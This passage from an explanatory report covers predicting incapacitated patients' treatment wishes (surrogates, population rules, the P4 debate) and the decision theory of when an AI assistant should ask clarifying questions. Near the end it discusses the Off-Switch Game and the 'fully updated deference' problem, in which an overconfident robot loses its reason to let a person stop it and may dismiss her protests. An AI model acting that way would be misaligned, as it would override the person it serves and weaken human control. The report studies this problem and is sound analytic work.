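Shalowitz and colleagues made the same comparison with a rule they had taken from earlier surveys. In one of these, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other surveys suggested that many Americans would want life-saving treatment if it gave them even a 1% chance of an acceptable life. The researchers combined these findings into what they called a population-based treatment indicator:

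- if there is at least a 1% chance that the patient will be able to reason, remember and communicate after treatment, predict that the patient wants it
- if there is a greater than 99% chance that the patient will permanently be unable to do these things, predict that the patient does not want it

They could not apply the rule to all 151 scenarios, so they left out those that didn't involve life-saving treatment, didn't describe the treatment or its likely result, described a result the surveys hadn't covered, or lacked data on what patients wanted. Many of the remaining scenarios used words such as "unlikely" to describe the chance of recovery instead of giving a probability. For these, the rule predicted refusal if the description was negative and acceptance if it was positive.

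The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the overall 68%, probably because the remaining scenarios were easier ones about familiar subjects such as comas and resuscitation. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule would match surrogates on harder questions.

A rule and a relative can also have the same average accuracy but make different mistakes. A rule that predicts the same wish for everyone in a coma is wrong about everyone in the minority, such as the quarter who did not refuse life support in the survey. A daughter who knows that her father belongs to that minority can get his case right, but she may be wrong about a wish he shares with most people.

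The rule and the surrogate are more useful together if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 78% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They would give the same answer in about 66% of cases, and that answer would be right about 93% of the time. When they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right, so doctors would know the case needed more thought. The real benefit would be smaller, because surrogates also know what most people want and will share some of the rule's mistakes.

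Accuracy scores also give every mistake equal weight. Keeping someone alive against their wishes and letting someone die who wanted to live are both serious mistakes, but a patient may consider one far worse than the other. The most common wish may therefore not be the least harmful assumption.

### What imagined illnesses cannot show

All these figures come from comparing a guess with what a person said about an imagined illness. Nobody can check whether the person would have said the same when ill. A patient who dies after doctors stop treatment can't comment on the decision. Earp and colleagues point out that if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed their views. They suggest testing predictions on people who are about to lose capacity, and checking again if they recover.

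Surrogates may also do worse in real life than in a study. Shalowitz and colleagues note that surrogates have to understand medical facts while stressed and grieving. Stress and grief don't affect a rule, but it still depends on a doctor's prognosis, which may be wrong.

A patient's wishes may also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable over time and across changes in health, but that about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If 30% of people changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, a perfect record of their original answers would be correct for only 70% of them. An old directive therefore needs the same check as any other old statement, even though it has more authority than a guess.

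It is also not entirely clear which wish to predict. A woman who dreads paralysis may find life worth living once she is paralysed. Substituted judgment is based on the wishes she held when she was last able to decide, but Earp and colleagues say doctors should still ask about her present attitudes as far as she can express them.

Even a patient's last competent choice might be the wrong thing to predict. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, and should not reject an intravenous drip just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. This agrees with the distinction between a wish and a passing urge, but it makes testing harder, because a study that asks people what they would choose can't easily show whether their answer expresses a value or a fear.

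### From the population to the person

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version of the population rule, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask large numbers of people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record characteristics such as their age, gender, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. Funer and Hempeler describe three ways to use the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates, serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

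Starke, Schopp and colleagues (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025) built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used data that hospitals are likely to have, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, reaching up to 70.6%.

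Always predicting "yes" would have been right for 63.3% of the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same Swiss survey programme, since that share wanted resuscitation. Starke and colleagues used a different sample, but the comparison suggests that machine learning improved on this simple default by only around seven percentage points. They also tested just one treatment decision, so the accuracy may be different for others.

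Developers also have to decide what a model should predict. In a BMJ blog post, a group planning a similar tool at a university hospital asked whether to train it on the resuscitation orders patients had or on the ones they would have wanted. Hospitals keep records of the orders but often not of what patients wanted. If the orders match patients' wishes as rarely as they did in the study that found 30.2% agreement, a model trained on them would mostly learn to predict hospital practice.

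Some critics object to predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people, even if the predictions are accurate. They argue that respecting a patient means deciding for reasons she would have accepted, and that nobody refuses a feeding tube because other women of her age would. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds to this objection by proposing a personalised version, known as the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on what the patient had written and done. This could include medical records, answers to questionnaires, emails, social media posts and shopping history, used with the patient's permission or, failing that, the surrogate's.

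One example is S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might indicate that most young women with her background would refuse it. The P4, using S's own writing, might indicate that she would want it. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family to decide.

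As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype, so the case for the P4's accuracy rests on related work. They cite Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models, which then answered a social survey as those people. The models matched people's answers about 85% as often as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but this figure is not the share of answers the models predicted correctly. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the models would have predicted 68% of answers correctly. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

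In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), seeing 20 of a person's earlier choices did little or nothing to help language models predict how that person would allocate kidneys between patients. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to choose, so the examples contained enough information about each person, but the language models didn't use it. The language models only had the examples in their prompts, so fine-tuning might work better. Choosing between strangers is also different from choosing one's own treatment.

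The P4 also has to meet a higher standard than its first proposal suggested. In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that surrogates' accuracy seemed to hover around chance, so the P4 would only have to be somewhat better. But surrogates' 68% is well above chance for a yes-or-no question. A fairer test would also compare the P4 with the population rule, since that rule costs very little and doesn't require reading a patient's emails.

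### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 would fail whatever the patient had written. If the patient's messages show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them and don't need a model to predict it. If they don't, a fine-tuned model will still produce an answer, but it will come from patterns in the general text on which the model was first trained. The answer is then another guess based on the population, and it is more misleading than one presented as such, because the family will think it comes from the patient.

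She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version of the case, Alice recently wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the family would learn more from the message itself, because it shows when she wrote it, to whom and how seriously, and fine-tuning loses most of that context.

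In another version, Alice belonged for years to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she often repeated this view. Lately she has told a friend about her doubts but hidden them from her family. A model that learns from how often she expressed each view would probably repeat the older one. Developers could give some sources more weight, but both views appear in private conversations with people close to her. Marchegiani adds that anyone who already knows which messages matter can read them instead of relying on a model.

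She proposes a search tool instead, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements in a patient's messages and show them word for word, with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements meant. She accepts that this would expose more private information than a prediction would, including things that other people had told the patient.

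The retriever would still have to interpret what it found. In Marchegiani's example, the retriever lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support and her remark that faith is important to her as evidence for it, though neither is a statement about life support. People can register as donors and still want every chance of recovery, so the tool's headings could mislead a family that trusted them.

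Her dilemma is also strongest when a patient's messages contain either a clear statement or nothing relevant. But many patients will have left weak evidence, such as how they talked about a relative's illness or coped with an earlier operation. If a patient had made ten independent remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse a treatment as from someone who would accept it, then by Bayes' rule the ten together would raise the probability of refusal from 50% to about 93%. A grieving family would find it hard to combine them correctly. A model could help, although nobody has shown that the P4 would do this well, and real remarks would rarely be independent.

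Earp and colleagues published their latest defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, but it answers an earlier version of her worry. Starke and Jox had warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem. They say developers can change how much of the model they retrain and how often it sees the patient's data, and experiments will show how far its predictions then reflect the patient's own views. They also expect the P4 to give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an email in which a patient said that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

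More training on the patient's data can't supply a wish that the data doesn't contain, so this reply doesn't resolve one side of the dilemma. It is also difficult to provide the promised reasons with fine-tuning alone. Marchegiani notes that no one can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message, so a family couldn't be sure that a reason was the real basis for the prediction. A system that retrieved the patient's messages and then predicted from them would avoid much of this problem, because the family could check the messages and disregard the prediction.

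The developers now seem to rely less on old messages. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a "patient co-pilot" that uses a person's responses to structured scenarios to learn how they weigh matters such as longevity, comfort and independence. This gives the model relevant evidence for more patients, but only for those who take part while they can still decide. They could also use that time to write an advance directive. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have the P4 draft one for the person to correct and approve, which would turn a prediction into the patient's own decision.

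### What patients and surrogates think of prediction

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some said it would give them a starting point, and one woman said it might reassure surrogates that they were "not alone in this mess". That relief could matter a great deal, because in an earlier study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of surrogates for patients in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Among those who made end-of-life decisions, nearly 82% did.

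Five of the 26 participants said they didn't need a predictor because they already knew what the patient wanted. The Swiss results suggest some of them were mistaken. A predictor that contradicted them might get the patient the right treatment, but it could also take away the confidence that protects surrogates from distress. Five participants feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny patients expensive care. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because the sample was small and doctors had referred the participants.

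People also have views about how a machine should represent them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2025), 15 people trained AI agents to represent them in care planning. The study compared the features participants asked for by how much independence these gave the agent and how much control they left to people. It explored how participants responded to being represented and did not measure whether the agents predicted their wishes correctly.

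Patients and surrogates disagree most clearly about who should have the final say. In the interviews, 24 of the 26 surrogates thought surrogates should decide whether to use a predictor, and some would rather choose what was best for the patient than what the patient would have chosen. Earlier studies found that most patients cared more about an accurate prediction of their wishes than about sparing their families stress. Howard and colleagues suggest that advance directives could let patients say how others should decide for them, including whether to use a predictor. They also advise patients to discuss this with their surrogate and to consider naming someone else if they can't agree.

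## Deciding whether to ask, act or state an assumption

Ana can answer a question, so her assistant doesn't have to predict her wishes the way doctors must for an unconscious patient. But every question interrupts her, and an assistant that asked about each photo would be no help. Her assistant can also act on its best guess, with or without telling her what it assumed. The right choice depends on how much her answer would improve what the assistant does and how much trouble the question would cause her.

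### What a question is worth

Decision theorists have had a measure of that improvement, the value of information, since the 1960s. M R and colleagues apply it to an assistant that is considering a clarifying question. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

V(*q*) = Σ P(*a*) × max E[U(*x*) | *a*] − max E[U(*x*)]

Here *q* is the question, *a* is a possible answer and *x* is an action the assistant could take. U(*x*) is what the action is worth to the person, and E means the average over the wishes she might hold, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each one is. The sum covers all possible answers, and "max" means that the assistant picks the best action. The assistant can pick a different action for each answer in the term before the minus sign, but has to pick a single action in the term after the minus sign, using what it already knows. It should ask only if V(*q*)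 is greater than the burden of asking, measured on the same scale.

After hearing "clear out my old photos, the phone is full", the assistant gives a probability of 9/13 to K (delete only the clutter) and 4/13 to D (delete everything older than a year). With the payoffs used earlier for the default, the two actions are worth:

- removing duplicates: 10 × 9/13 + 4 × 4/13 ≈ 8.15
- deleting everything: −100 × 9/13 + 10 × 4/13 ≈ −66.15

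An assistant that acts now should therefore remove the duplicates, for an expected value of 8.15. If it asks and Ana's answer is certain to be right, it can take the action she wants, which is worth 10 whichever action that is. The value of asking is the difference, about 1.85. If interrupting Ana subtracts 1 point, the assistant should ask. If she is driving and the interruption subtracts 3, the assistant should remove the duplicates without asking.

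The 1.85 is the 4/13 chance that Ana wants more space than she would otherwise get, multiplied by the 6 points she would gain. Preventing a disaster adds nothing to it, because the assistant wasn't going to delete everything anyway.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative for an assistant that updates its belief correctly and can choose from the same actions before and after the answer. This is because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this result and also show that the value is exactly zero if the assistant would do the same thing after every answer.

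### Answers that don't change the action

The assistant can learn a lot about Ana's wish by asking a question and still gain nothing from it, if no answer would change what it does. Suppose her answer is right 90% of the time whichever wish she holds, perhaps because she is in a hurry and sometimes misreads the question. If she answers "delete everything", the assistant's belief in D rises from 31% to 80%. But with these payoffs, deleting everything is the better choice only if that belief is above about 95%, so the assistant would remove just the duplicates whatever she said.

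| How often Ana's answer is right | Belief in D after she answers "delete everything" | What the assistant then does | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | Removes duplicates | 0 |
| 97% | 93% | Removes duplicates | 0 |
| 98% | 96% | Deletes everything | 0.29 |
| 99% | 98% | Deletes everything | 1.07 |
| 100% | 100% | Deletes everything | 1.85 |

Asking her is useful only if her answer is right more than about 97.6% of the time. The figure is high because a wrong deletion is worth −100. A recovery folder lowers the threshold for deleting to 71%, and the answer that is right 90% of the time is then worth about 0.62. Making an action reversible therefore makes imperfect answers more useful.

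Valuing questions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the assistant can ask two different questions, each answered correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If both answers point to D, the assistant's belief in D rises to about 97%, and deletion becomes the better choice. Together the questions are worth about 0.73, although either one alone is worth nothing. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would therefore never ask the first. M R and colleagues give this possibility as one reason why deciding what to ask is hard. An assistant can look further ahead, but the number of possible conversations to consider multiplies with every turn.

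### Why less uncertainty is not always better

Many systems choose their questions by information gain, which is how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely wishes and 0 when the system is certain of the wish. A typical system keeps asking until entropy falls below a threshold or it has used up its questions. The system doesn't need to know what any action is worth to the person, which is a practical advantage because payoffs such as −100 are hard to estimate.

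Ana's case shows the disadvantage of information gain. The assistant starts with an entropy of 0.89 bits. An answer that is right 90% of the time would remove 0.46 bits on average, more than half of the uncertainty. A system that relied on this measure would therefore rate the question highly, even though the answer never changes what the assistant does.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose later evidence raises the assistant's belief in D to 97%. The entropy is now only 0.19 bits, so an assistant following a threshold rule would probably stop asking. At 97%, deleting everything is the better action, with an expected value of 6.7. But an answer certain to be right would raise this to 10, so the question is worth 3.3. The question is worth more now than when the assistant was much less certain, because the assistant is about to do something Ana may be unable to undo.

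Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the rule based on information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two agree if asking carries no penalty and the only reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the person's true wish. That reward would suit a guessing game better than an assistant, since some of what an assistant doesn't know about a person makes no difference to the task.

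### Acting first and stating the assumption

The assistant can also learn Ana's wish from her reaction. If it removes the duplicates and she wanted more gone, she can say so, and it can then delete the rest. Suppose that a question costs her *c* points and a correction costs her *k*. If she always notices a wrong guess and her answers are always right, the expected values are:

- asking first: 10 − *c*
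- removing the duplicates and waiting for a correction: 10 − 0.31 × *k*

The 0.31 is the probability that she holds D and has to correct the assistant. A question takes up her time whatever she wants, while a correction does so only when the guess was wrong. So acting first is better if a correction takes less than 3.25 times as much of her time as a question. If the time for a question counts as a loss of 1 and the time for a correction as a loss of 2, acting first is worth 9.38 and asking is worth 9.

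Acting first works only if the assistant starts with the step that leaves the other possibility open and Ana notices a wrong guess. If she notices only half the time, acting first is worth about 8.77 in the same example, and asking is better.

Stating the assumption makes it more likely she will notice. The assistant can delete the duplicates and screenshots, then write, "I deleted only duplicates and screenshots. Tell me if you want the older photos gone too." If Ana holds K, she needn't reply, and if she holds D, she can ask for the older photos to be deleted. But the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as consent to something drastic, because she may not have read the message. A statement also doesn't help much if the assistant makes it while permanently deleting her pictures.

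For questions of fact, an assistant can also cover several meanings in one answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give three models' replies to the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" GPT-5.4-mini named the actor in the 1947 film and included the year, so a user who meant a remake could see that the answer was about a different film. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the actor from the 1994 version. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four productions. When allowed more than minimal reasoning, Gemini scored higher with such answers than with any of the question-asking methods the researchers tested on it.

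The scoring didn't penalise long answers, though, and a user who wanted one name may not want to read a list. An assistant also can't cover every meaning when the possible wishes require incompatible actions. Ana's assistant can describe both ways of clearing her phone, but it can't both keep and delete the same picture.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned the comparison between asking and acting into a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). It works with an existing language model and needs no further training. When a user asks an ambiguous factual question, REVOIR goes through four steps at each turn:

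1. The language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales these scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as its belief.
2. The model drafts the answer it would give now and rates how well it would serve each of the five possible users. The value of acting is the average rating, weighted by the belief, minus any cost to the user. If the user can correct the answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of trying again after a correction.
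3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines how each of the five users would reply, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and rates it. The value of asking is the average result for the best question, minus the cost of reading the question and replying.
4. REVOIR asks that question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it gives its answer.

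In this task, messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, and each extra word then adds to the penalty. Developers can therefore adjust REVOIR for people who mind questions more or less. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. It also relies on the language model to predict what each kind of user would say.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household with more than 230 objects. An assistant has to carry out tasks like making an omelette while respecting preferences it hasn't been told, such as using non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 59% of preferences for users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

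Some of that improvement came from the examples. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52% of preferences, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. With them, it did about 6 percentage points better than that assistant. REVOIR must have asked better questions or made better use of the answers, not only decided better when to ask, because the other assistant had far more chances to learn what the user wanted.

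The second test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. It compares stopping rules more closely, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that differed only in using information gain instead of the value of information. They also tested a rule of asking until entropy fell below a threshold, and ReAct, a standard prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the word limits apply to the assistant's messages.

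| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections when the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100-word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400-word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, 100-word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, 400-word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
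| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

The scores differ by only a few hundredths. The useful range is also narrow, since the model scored 0.495 without asking anything and 0.619 when it had the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. REVOIR's main advantage is getting similar scores with fewer questions. With the larger word limit, the version based on information gain asked nine questions and scored no better than REVOIR with two.

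The table also shows whether each method takes later corrections into account. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with the 400-word limit reduced its questions and corrections from 5.6 to 3.9, while the other methods all needed more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take this as evidence that only REVOIR adapts sensibly to corrections. That holds for six of the seven word limits they tried with this model. At the lowest limit, REVOIR asked half as many questions as before, but corrections brought the total slightly above its earlier level.

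More reasoning did not give ordinary models the same ability. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they understand it, without checking whether they have understood it correctly.

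### How far the tests apply to real people

A language model played the user in both of these tests. To check how realistic it was, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read recorded conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. They agreed with 90% of its acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users may therefore accept some answers that the simulated user would have corrected, which matters for an assistant that acts first and relies on corrections.

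The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, so that it sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies. Even when they made up a fifth of the user's replies, it still scored highest of the methods tested if its first answer was final.

M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask clarifying questions about image requests from which they had removed details, rewarding it for each detail it recovered. They tested it with 76 participants, who each saw a photograph, described it and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop. An image generator then produced a picture from the assistant's final description. The trained model produced closer matches to the photographs than the untrained one, and participants answered fewer of its questions, 2.8 per image compared with 4.9.

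The results also show why the number of questions is a poor measure of the time and effort that asking takes. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers. Conversations with the trained model averaged 267 words, compared with 195 for the untrained one, but took less time (440 seconds compared with 534). Someone typing on a phone might prefer more questions with shorter answers.

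The participants decided when to stop, so the study didn't test whether the model could. M R and colleagues tested that with simulated users, and the trained models usually stopped too early. The models recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details than a version that had to ask one question for each. During training, the models had always asked a fixed number of questions or continued until the user lost patience, so they had learned what to ask but hadn't practiced deciding when they had enough information.

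### When an assistant is too sure to ask

All of these calculations use the assistant's own belief, so an overconfident assistant will underestimate the value of asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a simple assistance game. A robot is considering an action that may help or harm a person, and only the person knows what the action is worth to them. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

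If U is the worth of the action and switching off is worth 0, the robot's three choices are worth:

- acting immediately: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the person: E[max(U, 0)]

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is at least as good as either of the other choices. The gain from waiting is the value of the information in the person's decision. This gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off, even without a rule that tells it to.

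The reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose that Ana's assistant can only delete everything older than a year or do nothing. If it is 99% sure that she wants deletion, acting immediately is worth 8.9 and letting her decide is worth 9.9. At 99.9%, the figures are 9.89 and 9.99, so interrupting her is no longer worthwhile if it does more than 0.1 of harm. At 100%, letting her decide adds no value.

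An assistant has even less reason to wait for a person's decision if people can make mistakes. Suppose Ana presses the wrong button 5% of the time. An assistant that is 99% sure should still let her decide, because waiting is worth 9.36 and acting is worth 8.9. At 99.9%, waiting is worth 9.49 and acting is worth 9.89, so by its own calculation the assistant would do better to act without her.

This is reasonable if the assistant's belief is accurate. But an assistant that is this sure when only 70% of people want deletion makes the mistake described earlier, which has an average value of −23. Letting people decide would have been worth 7 on average if they made no mistakes. The assistant couldn't discover the error by repeating its calculation, because the calculation uses the same mistaken belief.

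Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot defers to the person only because she can tell it something it doesn't know. As the robot learns more about her, it can eventually account for everything it expects her to say. If she then tells it to stop, her order doesn't change its belief, so it has no reason within the game to obey. This can happen even if the robot is still unsure what she wants, because it no longer expects her to reduce that uncertainty.

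One reply is that a robot with an accurate belief would by then know the person's wishes very well, so stopping it would usually be a mistake. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether designers can keep the belief accurate. More evidence can't correct a belief that leaves out the person's true wish. If Ana wants her photos moved to her laptop, an assistant that has become almost certain of D may dismiss her protests as a slip. REVOIR considers only five possible meanings at a time, all proposed by a language model, so it could make this kind of mistake too.

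A designer can reduce the danger with a rule that doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence, such as always asking before it permanently deletes something personal. The question will sometimes be unnecessary, but answering it takes Ana a few seconds, whereas a mistaken deletion could destroy pictures she can't replace.

### Written rules for asking

Developers put rules of this kind in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its first Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI told its models to "ask clarifying questions when necessary". By February 2025 it had changed this heading to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. Under the newer wording, a model can often go ahead with a task if it tells the user what it has assumed.

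That rule was a guideline, the lowest level of authority for an instruction in the Model Spec. In the version dated 27 October 2025, context, background knowledge or a user's history can override a guideline without anyone saying so (OpenAI, 2025). If Ana regularly ignores questions about formatting, for example, the model can stop asking them. This lets the model adjust to how much a person minds being interrupted, provided it interprets their behaviour correctly.

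The same version treats misunderstood requests as a safety risk. It directs models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. This resembles value-of-information reasoning, because whether to ask depends on what the model is about to do. OpenAI also wants models to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

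*Claude's Constitution*, in the version Anthropic published in January 2026, takes a similar approach to long autonomous tasks. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as by making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, when stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Both companies therefore give more weight to whether an action can be undone than to how unsure the model is.

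Neither company requires its models to calculate the value of a question. OpenAI argues for written defaults in general because deriving each answer from broad principles during a conversation would be impractical and would make models less predictable. REVOIR's processing load supports the point about practicality. With Llama-3.1-8B, it processed at least four times as much text per conversation as ReAct did. A written default avoids this extra processing. For example, when a model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters.

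However, words such as "appropriate" leave most of the decision to the model, and models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models complied with their developers' published rules, using the developers' models as judges. Anthropic's models complied in about 82% of cases and OpenAI's in about 76%. The study tested older models and used Anthropic's 2023 constitution. In a later evaluation of its own models, OpenAI reported overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for recent versions of GPT-5.

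Both evaluations cover many rules besides those about asking, and OpenAI's doesn't yet include tasks in which a model acts on files or other systems, where a wrong assumption can do the most damage. Judges can also apply a rule too literally. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because the rule on preventing harm called for generic advice and a disclaimer. A judge that applied a rule about clarifying questions just as literally might reward a model for asking Ana a question whose answer couldn't change what it did with her photos.

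## Choosing and wording the question

Once Ana's assistant has decided to ask about her photos, it has to choose what to ask and what kind of answer to invite. "What would you like me to do with your photos?" lets her say she wants them moved to her laptop, but she has to think of the options herself. "Should I delete everything older than a year?" takes her a second to answer, but if she says no, the assistant still has to guess what she wants.

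### Four forms of question

| Form | A question for Ana | What her answer reveals | What it demands of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "What matters to you in your old photos?" | Wishes and reasons the assistant may not have considered | Thinking and typing |
| Yes-or-no | "Do you want to keep any screenshots?" | Her view on one point the assistant already had in mind | A tap |
| Choice between options | "Should I delete only duplicates and screenshots, or everything older than a year?" | Which of the listed wishes is closest to hers | Reading and comparing |
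| Example to judge | "Do you want to keep this one?", below the photo of her passport | What she wants in a real case, even if she has no rule for it | A look and a tap for each example |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely wishes. If Ana might have any of eight wishes, the assistant needs at least three such questions. One multiple-choice question could identify her wish, if she were willing to read all eight options. Open answers have no such limit on information, so open questions suit the start of a task, when the assistant can't yet list the possible wishes.

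Yes-or-no questions work well for confirming a particular action, such as a permanent deletion. A choice between options works well when the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to a few, but it misleads if the person's real wish isn't among them. Adding "or something else?" reduces that risk and takes little effort.

Examples help when people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it, but the assistant has to generalise from them. If Ana keeps the passport photo, she may want to keep all her documents or only that one. The wording of a question, whatever its form, can also influence the answer.

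### GATE: a language model as interviewer

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared three of these forms in an approach they called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They told GPT-4 what it had to find out, showed it the conversation so far, and asked it to write a short question, free of unexplained jargon, that would reveal the most beyond what it had already asked. Depending on the version, GPT-4 wrote open questions, yes-or-no questions or made-up examples for the person to judge.

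After five minutes of questions, the person gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each one. A method scored well if GPT-4 gave high probabilities to the person's actual verdicts and did so early in the five minutes.

The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. Yes-or-no questions did better than these paragraphs on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to rule out chance in the bread result. On articles, open questions did significantly better than asking people to judge existing articles. Participants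 generally found yes-or-no questions and examples less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

The email addresses show why examples can be useful. For these, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Of the three forms, only invented examples gave a statistically significant improvement over asking nothing. People seem to have had opinions about particular addresses but no complete rule.

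### OPEN: choosing questions by calculation

GPT-4 chose its questions without keeping any explicit record of what it was unsure about. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, left that choice to a calculation. Their method, OPEN, uses Bayesian experimental design, a statistical technique for picking the experiment that should teach the most. For news articles, it works like this:

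1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The program represents a reader's wish as ten weights, one for each feature. It starts with a sample of many possible sets of weights, which vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers every choice between two options with two features each, and picks the choice with the highest expected information gain.
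4. GPT-4 turns this choice into an ordinary question and adds an invented article to illustrate each option.
5. After the reader chooses, the program gives more influence to the sets of weights that predicted the answer and less to the others. It then returns to step 3.

Ten features make 45 possible pairs, and therefore 990 possible questions. To predict an answer, the program adds up the reader's weights for each option and applies a standard formula for choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

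P(*A* rather than *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of *A* − score of *B*)))

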